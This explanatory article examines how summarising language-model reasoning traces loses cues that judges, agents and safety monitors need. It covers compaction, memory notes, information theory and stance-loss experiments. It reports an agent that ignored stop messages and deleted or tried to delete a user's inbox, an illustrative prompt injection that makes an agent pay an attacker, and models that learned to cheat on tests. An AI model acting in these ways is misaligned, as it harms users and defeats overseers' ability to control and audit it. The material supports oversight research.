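# What is lost when a model's reasoning is summarised: rationale compression and cue loss

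## What gets shortened when a model's reasoning is summarised, and who reads the result?

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they give a final answer. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the full text of this work, in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result and drops the approach if it fails. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Few people want to read that much, so developers build systems that shorten the trace, and people make decisions from the short version. Rationale compression is this shortening, and cue loss is the damage it does when the short version lacks a detail on which the decision depended.

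### Why models write traces

Language models need written notes for hard problems because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer produces one token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result reached in a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token as input. The text therefore works as a memory for intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the written text at some point.

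On easier problems, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to reason in writing from the necessity of doing so, and they consider propensity the less dependable of the two for finding out what a model is doing. Even on a hard problem, the trace can leave out reasoning that affected the answer.

Reasoning traces aren't written for readers. In training, developers mostly reward a correct final answer and leave the trace unsupervised, so its contents depend on what helped the model get the answer right.

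### From input to verdict

Suppose a purchasing department gives a model a folder of emails and press cuttings and asks whether to keep ordering from a supplier. The model writes a long reasoning trace that includes the words "supplier reportedly insolvent, unconfirmed". A second model summarises the trace in at most a hundred words and shortens that phrase to "supplier insolvent". The head of purchasing reads the summary and cancels the contract. If she had read the full trace, she would have phoned the supplier first.

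The case has six parts, and they come in the same order wherever a system shortens reasoning for somebody else's use:

input → trace → compressor → shortened text → judge → verdict

The *compressor* is whatever shortens the text, usually a language model with a length limit. The shortened text may be a *rationale*, which states the reasons for an answer. The model can write a rationale directly, or a compressor can condense one from the trace. The shortened text may also be a *buffer*, which is a set of short notes that replaces earlier text and is all that a later step can read. The *judge* is the model, program or person that reads the text and gives a verdict on a question about it. In the example, the judge is the head of purchasing and the verdict is the cancellation.

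A *cue* is a piece of information in the text whose presence changes the judge's verdict. Here, the words "reportedly" and "unconfirmed" make up the cue. *Cue loss* occurs when the shortened text omits a cue that the longer text contained. Whether some words are a cue depends on the question. If the head of purchasing had only wanted a list of suppliers to look into, the same two words would have made no difference, and the short version would have served her well.

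Cue loss can also occur when the summary is accurate. If the supplier really is insolvent, every word of the short version is true, but she has still cancelled a contract without knowing that nobody had checked. A short text generally can't keep every distinction that a long one makes, so a summary will eventually omit one that somebody needed.

### Where the shortening happens

Most users encounter shortened reasoning on screen. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning traces of the models they host and sell access to, and offer summaries that customers generally have to request. OpenAI includes a summary only on request, Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries as off by default, and according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the newest Claude models return an empty field instead of a summary unless the developer changes a setting. At Anthropic, a different model writes the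 summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Customers pay for the full trace even when they receive only a summary or no summary.

These summaries can be chatty. OpenAI's sample, for a question asking for the capital of France, is a first-person paragraph containing a remark that the fact is well known, the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and a decision to keep the reply brief.

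The providers give brief reasons for withholding the raw traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer that showed raw traces to everyone might come under pressure to train them to look harmless, which would make them less valuable as evidence. They make no recommendation either way. OpenAI makes an exception for its gpt-oss models, whose weights it has published so that others can run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that a service running these models can return the full raw trace.

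Developers and users read the displayed summaries. Google tells developers to analyse them to understand failures and improve prompts. A user may be watching an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in steps with tools such as a web browser or a file editor, and may have to decide whether to let it continue. Some Claude models write a progress note for the user between steps. The user sees a summary of the note, normally a sentence or two, but the model receives the full note when the customer's software sends it back for the next step.

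Agents also shorten text for their own use. A model can read only a limited amount at once, its *context window*, and an agent that works for hours fills the window with messages, tool results and traces. Providers therefore offer compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* listed a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. The standard instruction was to write a summary, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", that would let the model continue the task once it could no longer access the raw history. The same model then reads the summary to decide what to do next.

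Developers compact conversations to save space and because responses get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The same page advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". Anthropic thus acknowledges that cue loss occurs in ordinary use, though it gives no figure for how often. Developers who use Anthropic's service can read the summary and look for what is missing. OpenAI's customers cannot, because OpenAI returns the compacted text in an encrypted form that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

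Some compressors use rules instead of a language model. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how a developer can have the system clear old tool results or old reasoning instead of summarising them. The model then continues from what remains.

Long-term memory is a store outside the context window where an agent keeps notes to read later. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, by default warns a model with such a store to save what it needs before compaction begins. Anthropic teaches developers to keep session notes up to date in the background, so that a summary is ready when the window fills. Once the original text is removed, the agent loses whatever it failed to save and must decide from its notes what it already knows and what it has to look up again. Inspect also lets the developer assign the summary to a different model from the one that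 will read it, so the model writing the summary may be unfamiliar with the task.

Other systems shorten a trace while the model is still writing it. *Memento* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues) trains models to stop at intervals, write a terse note on the reasoning so far, and continue without the text that the note replaces. In its training data, the notes for each problem total under 2,000 tokens and replace about 11,000 tokens of reasoning. In *State commitment learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model alternates between hidden reasoning and visible answers. The system erases each stretch of hidden reasoning before the next one starts, leaving only the visible answers.

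Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious approach in *LightThinker++*, arguing that irreversibly losing intermediate details can block later steps. Their system summarises each finished step but keeps the original in storage, and the model can issue commands to expand a summary into the full text or collapse it again. In their tests on long search tasks, the system's context still stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens past round 80, while an ordinary agent's grew to 100,000 within 60 rounds. In all these designs, the reader is a model that is partway through its own problem and has to choose its next step.

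Finally, one agent may report to another. A lead agent splits a task among other agents and gets back a page or a paragraph from each. It decides whether to accept a result, ask again or build on it, and it may have no access to the traces behind the reports. Changing models mid-conversation can have a similar effect, because Anthropic's models can read one another's reasoning only in certain pairings. A conversation that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 up to Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own service keeps its earlier reasoning. In the opposite direction, the service drops the reasoning without an error message, and the new model must continue from the visible messages and tool results.

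### Three readers with different needs

These shortened texts go to three kinds of reader: the same model continuing its task, a judge scoring the result, and a person or monitor auditing the model's conduct. A text that suits one reader can be useless to another.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills opens a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, and it sends money to the attacker's account. Korbak and colleagues observe that when a model falls for such a trick, the reason often appears openly in its trace, in words such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If a compressor reduced the episode to "Invoice 7731 paid, 4,000 euros. Next: file the receipt", the summary would omit that reason.

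The agent itself can easily continue from that note. It needs to know that the payment went out, so that it doesn't pay twice, and it needs the exact amount and invoice number. It has little use for the steps that led there. Ding and colleagues argue that old scratch work can even do harm, because later steps may come to depend on failed attempts and dead ends. They consider a set of retained answers good if the model does at least as well on what follows without the hidden reasoning as with it. The note about the invoice would pass such a test if the only remaining task were to file a receipt.

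A judge who scores the result needs the details relevant to its question. The note is enough to tell whether the agent recorded the payment, but to tell whether the right company received the money, the judge needs the account number the agent used, which the compressor has left out. The judge has an advantage over other readers because whoever sets up the scoring usually knows the question beforehand and can tell the compressor what to keep.

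Auditors often lack that advantage. They want to know why the agent acted as it did, and they may think to ask only after something has gone wrong. Some auditors are programs, such as the *monitor* Korbak and colleagues describe, an automated system that reads the trace and other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or order a closer review. A monitor with the full trace can read the sentence about the website, but one with only the note sees a routine payment. Auditors look for details like the odd motive and the abandoned attempt, which the agent doesn't need to continue the task. If the compressor's instructions mention only continuing the task, nothing in them calls for keeping those details.

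Limited access makes auditing harder. A provider can run a monitor on the raw traces of its own models, but a customer who builds a monitor for a hosted model can use only the displayed summary. At Anthropic, a second model writes that summary, and the customer cannot compare it with the original to see what was omitted.

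## Why can an accurate summary still leave the judge unable to decide?

The summary that reached the head of purchasing would have contained the words "supplier insolvent" whether or not anybody had confirmed the news. A summary can be accurate and still not help to answer a question, because it helps only if it would read differently when the answer is different.

### Sufficient for which question?

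A shortened text is *sufficient* for a question if a judge can answer that question as well from it as from the full text. The same text may be sufficient for one question and useless for another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech as their example. A transcript is far more compact than a recording and keeps the speaker's words, but it leaves out the features of the sound that someone would need to identify the speaker. They argue that extracting a relevant summary has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what it should be relevant to.

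We can measure the loss with information theory. Let Z be the reasoning trace, S the summary and Y the property the judge wants to establish, such as whether anybody had confirmed the insolvency. The *mutual information* I(Y;Z) is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the judge starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question, I(Y;Z) is one bit when the trace always settles the question and zero when the trace reads the same whichever answer is true.

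The *data-processing inequality* states that processing a text cannot increase what it carries about Y:

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;Z)

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states the data processing inequality for any function applied to data. The function's output can't contain more information about Y than the data does. This also holds for a compressor that makes some random choices, as language models usually do. When the two amounts are equal, the summary has lost no information about Y and is sufficient in the strictest sense.

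The inequality is guaranteed only if the compressor has no information about Y in the particular case beyond what is in the trace. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) describes this as a Markov condition, which guarantees that the compressed version contains nothing about the target that the source lacks. General knowledge, such as what "insolvent" means, doesn't break the condition because it is the same in every case, but information about the case from outside the trace does. For example, a compressor that also reads the purchasing department's emails could write "unconfirmed" in the summary even if the trace never mentioned it, and the summary might then contain more information about Y than the trace does.

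We can handle this by assuming the reader already has the extra material, X. The inequality then becomes I(Y;S|X) ≤ I(Y;Z|X), where the bar means "given X". It compares what the summary and the trace each add for someone who has read the emails. A judge who hasn't read them could still learn more from the summary than from the trace.

### A leaked answer key

Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions after somebody has accidentally left an answer key among its files. The key influences 50 of the answers but not the other 50. A judge must decide whether the key influenced each answer, and the only evidence is whether the text mentions the key.

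The traces mention the key in 44 of the 50 influenced cases. They also mention it in 5 of the other 50, where the model worked out the answer without relying on it. The summaries keep 16 of the 44 mentions and 1 of the 5. Every summary still gives true reasons that support its answer.

| What the text contains | Key influenced the answer | Key had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the key | 44 | 5 |
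| Trace doesn't mention it | 6 | 45 |
| Summary mentions the key | 16 | 1 |
| Summary doesn't mention it | 34 | 49 |

The judge's best policy is to decide "influenced" when the text mentions the key and "not influenced" when it doesn't. This gives 44 + 45 = 89 correct verdicts with the traces and 16 + 49 = 65 with the summaries. Guessing would give about 50.

Summaries mislead the judge when they don't mention the key. A mention is slightly stronger evidence of influence in a summary, where the key had influenced the answer in 16 of 17 cases, than in a trace, where it had done so in 44 of 49. But when a trace doesn't mention the key, the key had no influence in 45 of 51 cases (88 percent), compared with 49 of 83 (59 percent) for summaries. A judge who relies on summaries will therefore wrongly conclude that 34 of the 50 influenced answers were not influenced, and each of those 34 summaries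 contains a sound argument.

To get the loss in bits, start with the judge's uncertainty before reading, which is 1 bit because the two possibilities are equally likely. If the key influenced a share p of some group of answers, the uncertainty about any one of them is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the average of h over the two groups, those with a mention and those without, weighted by their size:

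- Traces: 0.49 × h(44/49) + 0.51 × h(6/51) = 0.49 × 0.475 + 0.51 × 0.523 ≈ 0.50 bits, so the information about influence is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits.
- Summaries: 0.17 × h(16/17) + 0.83 × h(34/83) = 0.17 × 0.323 + 0.83 × 0.976 ≈ 0.87 bits, so the information about influence is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 bits.

The summaries therefore keep a little over a quarter of the information about influence.

A more capable judge could not make up for this. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. The minimum is 0.119 bits for 70 percent accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90 percent and 0.919 bits for 99 percent. By the same formula, a judge with 0.13 bits can be right at most about 71 percent of the time.

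However, a summary can lose information without changing the judge's verdict. If it weakens the evidence so that a judge who would have been 95 percent sure of a yes is only 70 percent sure, the judge still answers yes. For a yes-or-no decision, then, a summary can be good enough without being sufficient in the strict sense.

### What a target of correct answers leaves out

Anyone who sets up a compressor has to decide what it should keep. Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck* as a general rule: keep what predicts a chosen target, and pay for length. The "length" in their formula is the amount of information the summary retains about the original text. If T is the target, the rule is to choose summaries that minimise

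I(S;Z) − β I(S;T)

The first term penalises everything the summary retains, and the second rewards retaining what predicts the target. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 every text receives the same summary, and as β grows the summaries become more detailed. Tishby and colleagues point out that no single value of β is right.

In their solution, the penalty for matching a text with a given summary depends on how far the summary's prediction of the target differs from the text's prediction. The rule therefore treats two texts identically if they predict the target in exactly the same way, however much their other details differ.

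Suppose the target is whether the answer is correct. Two traces reach answer C by the same valid argument, but one also mentions that C matches the key in the folder. If both answers are equally likely to be correct, the rule gives no reason to distinguish the two traces, and the judge can't tell from the summaries which model used the key. The rule would keep the mention only if it helped predict correctness, for example because answers taken from the key were right more often.

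In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) apply a related rule to the traces themselves. In training, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for every token in its trace. The penalty is larger for tokens to which a separate language model assigns a lower probability. With a mild penalty, one model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 1.5 percentage points of average accuracy on mathematics tests while its traces became about 24 percent shorter.

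That compression did not reduce accuracy. But the reward gives no credit for a remark that only a judge would need. A remark about a stray answer key might even be penalised more than a routine step of algebra, because it is less predictable. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that training for shorter traces changes the same parameters that a model's trustworthy behaviour depends on, so a model that stays accurate may still become less trustworthy.

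Anwar and colleagues formalise the difference between information that helps a model produce its answer and information that helps a judge assess it. They consider a judged property that depends on the model's output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They show that the information a trace carries about the output divides exactly into information about the judged property and information about everything else in the output. A trace can therefore be informative about the output, and even necessary for producing it, without helping the judge. For example, it might reveal which algorithm the program will use but nothing about whether the program will cheat.

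Anwar and colleagues' account fits the leaked key less well, because the output may not show the key's influence. An answer of C looks the same whether it was copied or worked out. They say it is unclear whether their model covers properties of the process that produced an answer. The data-processing inequality does cover them, because Y can be any property of the case.

A detail can survive even when the target gives no reason to keep it. Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks where a cheat earned the same reward as an honest solution. In one condition, which put no pressure on the traces, the models were cheating more than 95 percent of the time on both mathematics and coding by the end of training. A monitor reading the traces was right only about 32 percent of the time on mathematics but about 92 percent of the time on coding, although the models weren't rewarded for revealing traces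 on either. Length pressure doesn't always remove the evidence either. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to give correct answers with short traces mostly remained monitorable, except under the heaviest compression.

### A rationale without its question

Judges can also lack information because they never see the problem. In some older systems, one model wrote a rationale and a second model chose the answer from the rationale alone. This design was attractive because the answer had to be based on the rationale, but it assumes that a good rationale is sufficient by itself. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested that assumption in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*.

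People wrote the rationales to explain the correct answers. One question asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale was that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Somebody who knows the question can easily pick "have fun", but without the question it isn't clear whether the answer should be an activity, a flavour or an illness.

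Wiegreffe and her co-authors trained one model to answer from the rationale and the answer choices, and another that also received the question. On two versions of a commonsense test, adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent and from 68.6 to 80.8 percent. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy only from 97.7 to 98.7 percent. The people who collected that dataset had told the writers to make their rationales self-contained, which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest is why the gap was small. Across all three datasets, adding the rationale to the question improved accuracy by about 8 to 21 points over the question alone.

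The missing information in this experiment was in the question, and no compressor had removed anything from a trace. The models also had to find the correct answer rather than detect what had influenced an answer. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate rationale written by a person for readers who have the question can leave a reader without the question unable to choose an answer.

Training can also build in the assumption that the prompt is always available. Massoli and colleagues make this assumption and reward traces for supplying what the prompt lacks. That makes sense for the model producing the answer, because it can still read the prompt. But a judge who receives only a summary of the trace may lack information that the trace left out because it was already in the prompt.

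### Ideal and limited readers

The data-processing inequality applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything a text contains about the question. Real judges skim, lose track of long arguments and overlook things, so a shorter text can be better for them.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but in practice most readers can learn nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information* as how much a text improves a reader's predictions when the reader can use only a specified set of methods. Decrypting the message increases its usable information from almost nothing to a great deal.

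On this measure, processing can make a text more informative. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the original inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A summary can likewise help a hurried auditor by moving a remark about the answer key from the middle of a long trace to the first line.

The invented example shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose the judge overlooks some of the mentions in the long traces and notices only a share r of them. The judge then catches 44r of the influenced answers and wrongly accuses 5r of the others, so the number of correct verdicts is

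44r + (50 − 5r) = 50 + 39r

A judge who notices everything gets 89, as before. One who notices a quarter of the mentions gets about 60, less than the 65 they would get from the summaries. The two texts are equally good when r, the share of mentions noticed, is about 0.38, assuming the judge misses nothing in the short summaries. Below that level the judge does better with the summaries, even though they have lost most of the evidence.

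Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall of real monitors to two kinds of error. A monitor may misunderstand the trace and so expect the wrong output from the model, which they call the *information gap*. It may also fail to recognise the property it is looking for even when it knows the output, which they call *elicitation error*. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and cite monitors that were distracted by misleading justifications or hijacked by planted instructions. A summary could improve the verdict by removing such distractions, but would make it worse by repeating the misleading justification and dropping the evidence against it.

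Theory therefore gives an upper limit on what anyone can learn from a summary, but only experiments with real judges can show whether a particular judge will do worse with one. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which shortening helped. Small language models condensed long documents, and a larger model used the condensed versions to answer questions. With compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system beat GPT-4o working alone by 4 percentage points on a set of invented medical records. On company financial reports, it reached 97 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy.

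The compressors had an important advantage in these tests because each received the question before it wrote its summary. Even so, nearly two thirds of the faulty summaries that He and colleagues examined contained no answer or lacked some of the details needed for one. About 36 percent contained a wrong answer instead.

He and colleagues also estimated how much information the summaries carried about the source documents, given the question. Summaries with more information per token generally led to better results. But the measure includes everything a summary reveals about the document, so a summary can score high and still omit the one fact a judge needs.

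A larger reader did little to make up for a weak compressor. Increasing the compressor from roughly 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy on the medical records by 60 percent. Increasing the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved it by only 12 percent, and improved accuracy on the financial reports by no more than 1 percent. We would expect this from the inequality, because once a reader can use nearly everything in a short text, a stronger reader has little left to gain.

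## Which details disappear when notes are shortened?

A careful judge may notice the gap when a compressor drops a whole claim, but the loss is harder to notice when the compressor keeps the claim and drops only the word "reportedly", because the shortened text still looks complete.

### Kinds of loss

The simplest loss is a claim or figure that disappears. Zhu and colleagues found an example in the first version of their system, which compressed each step of reasoning into a few internal states instead of words. From the model's wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, Zhu and colleagues infer that one compression step lost a number:

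> Before: 8,000; 4,000; 24,000
>
> After: 4,000; 24,000

The model found the correct answer in its reasoning but used 4,000 in the wrong place in its final solution. Zhu and colleagues report that such failures are common on this test.

A note that keeps a conclusion but not the work behind it can be worse than no note. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, describes tests in which a model's memory contained an error and the model then received a correction. A model whose memory held only the wrong conclusion tended to repeat it confidently, while a model with an empty memory declined to answer. When a memory of the same length held the source information instead, models could correct the error, as long as that information was compact and easy to identify.

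A claim can also survive without its *stance*, which is how well the text supports it: who said it, when, and how certain it is. The supplier's insolvency lost its stance when the compressor removed "reportedly" and "unconfirmed". Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives an example from mem0, a memory system for agents, which stored a rumour as a fact:

Rewriting a note can remove signs of uncertainty and context. For example, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" was rewritten as "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026." The new version adds an approximate date but omits the reorg and turns having admin access into a promotion. It also drops "Rumor has it", so a reader can no longer tell that the claim was unconfirmed.

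The system removed the rumour and added a date that wasn't in the original. Kwon's software checks for five kinds of loss: a missing denial, condition, hedge, attribution or date. Losing a denial reverses the claim, while losing any of the others makes the claim look firmer or more general than it was.

A specific statement can become a general one. Kwon gives this example:

> Before: "Alice can access the test server"
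>
> After: "Alice has server access"

An agent that controls access might read the second line and let Alice into every server. Kwon's software doesn't check for this error. The obvious warning sign is a noun that has lost its modifier, but this also appeared in 86 of 89 notes that were fine, because ordinary shortening often drops modifiers. Separating the harmful cases from the rest requires knowing that a test server is only one kind of server.

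When two sources disagree, a compressor may keep one and drop the other. The disagreement below comes from Kwon's test material, and the shortened line is invented:

> Before: Support counted 18 affected accounts; the data team counted 25.
>
> After: There were 18 affected accounts.

A judge who reads only the second line has no reason to ask for a recount.

Finally, a compressor can drop a rejected alternative because the final result doesn't depend on it. In this invented example, an agent has fixed a fault:

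Suppose the full notes say that restarting the server cleared the error but deleted the queue, and that raising the timeout also cleared it. If they are shortened to "Fixed the error by raising the timeout", the reader no longer learns that a restart also clears the error or that it deletes the queue.

If the error returns, the agent may try a restart and delete the queue again.

Standing instructions are at risk for a similar reason. They apply to the whole task, so a summary of what the agent has done so far can easily omit them. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an example in a post that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent connected to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so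 large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction".

Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue attributes what happened to the loss of an older instruction, but that explanation may be incomplete. A screenshot shows that the agent also ignored three new messages telling it to stop, which the lost instruction doesn't obviously explain.

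### How often notes lose their stance

Kwon first studied stance loss in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), using a casual, hedged remark that somebody was an administrator. Two memory products that summarise their input turned the remark into a confident, dated statement in all five phrasings Kwon tried. Kwon then ran mem0 with four language models as the compressor, and each removed the hedge in at least four of the five phrasings. A product that stored the remark word for word didn't have this problem. The summarising step therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model.

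However, keeping a hedge doesn't guarantee that the next model will act on it. When Kwon gave models a memory that described someone as "reportedly an admin", GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model ignored the hedge in all 19 of their decisions to grant access. A Claude Sonnet model pointed out in 18 of 19 decisions that nobody had verified the clearance but granted access anyway, so the hedge was not a cue in those cases.

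In *FACTWASH*, Kwon compared memory notes made from conversations written to contain hearsay with notes made from business emails at the energy company Enron. Of 20 bad notes from the conversations, 11 (55 percent) had lost their stance. Of 29 bad notes from the emails, only 2 (7 percent) had, and the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, one note described Lynn as working with Steve in logistics, when the email's sender had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report.

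These percentages are shares of the bad notes, so they don't measure how often a note goes bad. Kwon treats 55 percent as an upper limit for conversations, because the test conversations were designed to contain hearsay. Kwon was the only person to label the email notes, and on a second pass agreed with the original labels only 70 percent of the time. In business email, invented claims were a bigger problem than stance loss. The difference between conversations and email is large enough to suggest that stance loss mainly affects systems that record what people tell each other.

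Kwon also gave mem0 ten hedged remarks. It stored eight notes, and Kwon's software flagged five of them for losing stance. Two of the remarks produced no note. The software also wrongly flagged one of five notes made from confident statements. These results come from a single run, and the same remark could produce a misleading note in one run and nothing in another.

Language models often miss this kind of loss when they review notes. Kwon asked two models whether each of 44 real memory notes would mislead a later reader. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the 20 bad notes and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. When the models passed a bad note, they explained that it had captured the core fact. That was often true, but they overlooked what had happened to the support for that fact.

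### The same claim written two ways

In a follow-up, Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether stance survives better when a note states it in a more prominent form. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects including office projects, medicine, news and scheduling, and put each into two formats. The claim about the supplier would look like this with its stance in labelled fields:

```
The supplier is insolvent
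SOURCE: trade newspaper
CERTAINTY: unconfirmed
```

and like this with its stance in brackets:

```
The supplier is insolvent (per trade newspaper; unconfirmed)
```

Kwon placed each version of a claim among mundane notes about things like meeting times, eight notes in all, and told two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, to shorten the whole set to 25 words or to 12. Both versions had the same neighbouring notes in the same order, so only the format differed. With three attempts at each length, each model had 360 trials per format.

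A model then read the shortened text, without access to the original note or its format, and classified whether the text presented the claim as established fact, presented it with some qualification, or didn't contain it.

Haiku 4.5 kept the stance in 30.3 percent of trials with labelled fields and 14.4 percent with brackets. Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1 and 40.8 percent, respectively. The gap is too widespread to be explained by a few unusual claims. On Haiku, labelled fields did better for 37 claims and brackets for 2, with 21 ties. On Sonnet, labelled fields did better for 30 and brackets for 8, with 22 ties.

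The rest of the trials include two different failures, because the compressor could drop the claim or store it as a bare fact. For Haiku, the outcomes were:

| Length limit and format | Stance kept | Stored as bare fact | Claim dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words, labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| 25 words, brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |
| Both limits combined, labelled fields | 30% | 14% | 55% |
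| Both limits combined, brackets | 14% | 22% | 63% |

With a 25-word limit, Haiku dropped similar shares of bracketed claims and claims in labelled fields, but it stored the bracketed ones as bare facts more than twice as often. With a 12-word limit, it usually dropped the claim in either format. Across both limits, about half of the benefit of labelled fields for Haiku came from dropping fewer claims and half from storing fewer as bare facts. Sonnet dropped about a third of the claims in each format, so labelled fields helped it almost entirely by preserving the stance of the claims it kept.

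A claim stored as bare fact is probably the more dangerous failure for a judge, because nothing prompts them to check it. Labelling claims made this failure less common. In Haiku's shortened texts, about 61 percent of the surviving bracketed claims had become bare facts, compared with about 32 percent of the surviving labelled claims.

Labelled fields worked least well for claims whose sources disagreed. In one case, the sales team thought the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship, while the account plan named Berlin. The format had only one source field, so both attributions had to go in it. Across the seven claims of this type, labelled fields had a 12-point advantage on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source per claim but hasn't tested it.

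Kwon began with ten of the 60 claims, all about office work, which showed a difference of only 3.7 points on each model and no clear effect. Kwon added the other fifty later, and could have favoured wordings that produced the expected result, even without meaning to.

To test whether the original result came from choosing claims after seeing which ones worked, Kwon wrote 60 new claims and published them with a prediction before running the test. Kwon predicted that labelled fields would lead brackets by 8 to 25 points on Haiku. They led by 15.6 points, 28.6 percent to 13.1 percent, and did better on 38 claims, while brackets did better on 1. This makes selection an unlikely explanation for the original result. But Kwon wrote both sets of claims to the same specification and ran the replication on only one of the two models.

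### Labels, wording or length?

Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways at once. They name the source and the certainty, put them on separate lines and make the note slightly longer. Kwon therefore wrote the original 60 claims in four more formats and compared pairs of formats to estimate the effect of each change. These are the changes in stance kept, in percentage points:

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
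|---|---|---|
| Add labels to stance already on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Take the stance out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then put it into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Move it from brackets to separate lines, without labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Keep the brackets and add an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Adding labels was the only change with a statistically clear benefit on both models. Full sentences made the largest difference on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong general advice about wording.

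Kwon found that extra length didn't help on either model. The notes with the irrelevant sentence were the longest of the six formats, but they kept no more stance than the short bracketed notes. On Sonnet they appeared to do worse, but the difference reversed to +5.8 when Kwon scored the same texts with the *FACTWASH* software, which uses word lists instead of a language model, so Kwon doesn't claim that extra length hurt.

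The software's scores also showed almost no benefit from labels, with −1.1 points on Haiku and +0.3 on Sonnet. Kwon expected this, because the word lists don't recognise an entry such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a hedge. The evidence for labels in particular therefore depends on a language model's reading of the texts. In the overall comparison, labelled fields still scored higher than brackets on both models when measured by the software.

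Kwon checked the model's readings by labelling 50 of the shortened texts by hand, and the hand labels matched the model's readings on 86 percent. Six of the seven disagreements involved bracketed notes. Kwon printed all seven and concluded that the hand labelling had probably missed claims in dense lists. The sample was too small to rule out an error as large as the effect.

Kwon had expected compressors to treat bracketed stance as phrasing and labelled stance as content. The results fit that idea but don't establish it, because the two models responded to different changes. Labels may not be necessary, since Kwon found no clear difference between labelled fields and full sentences that stated the source and certainty. However, the experiment couldn't show that the two work equally well. Labels do have the practical advantage that a program can check whether the fields are present.

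*Explicit, Not Longer* is a preprint by one author, and its results come from hand-written English claims and two models from one provider, which also supplied the model readers. Kwon found no clear effect when looser length limits left room for most of the notes. It is hard to say which limit resembles an agent's compaction, because a compaction summary can be much longer than 25 words but may have to replace 150,000 tokens.

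### When an agent can lose its earlier reasoning

Losing a detail need not harm an agent that can find the information elsewhere. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* by deleting an agent's earlier reasoning while it worked. They kept its actions, tool calls and tool results, so the agent could still see what it had done and what the results were.

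One experiment ran DeepSeek V4 Flash as an agent on 80 tasks from a benchmark of long tasks in coding, office work, security and web browsing. The agent averaged 62.7 points out of 100 with its full reasoning history and 71.8 when the system deleted all reasoning from completed steps. Deletion also reduced the total input the agent read by about 64 percent.

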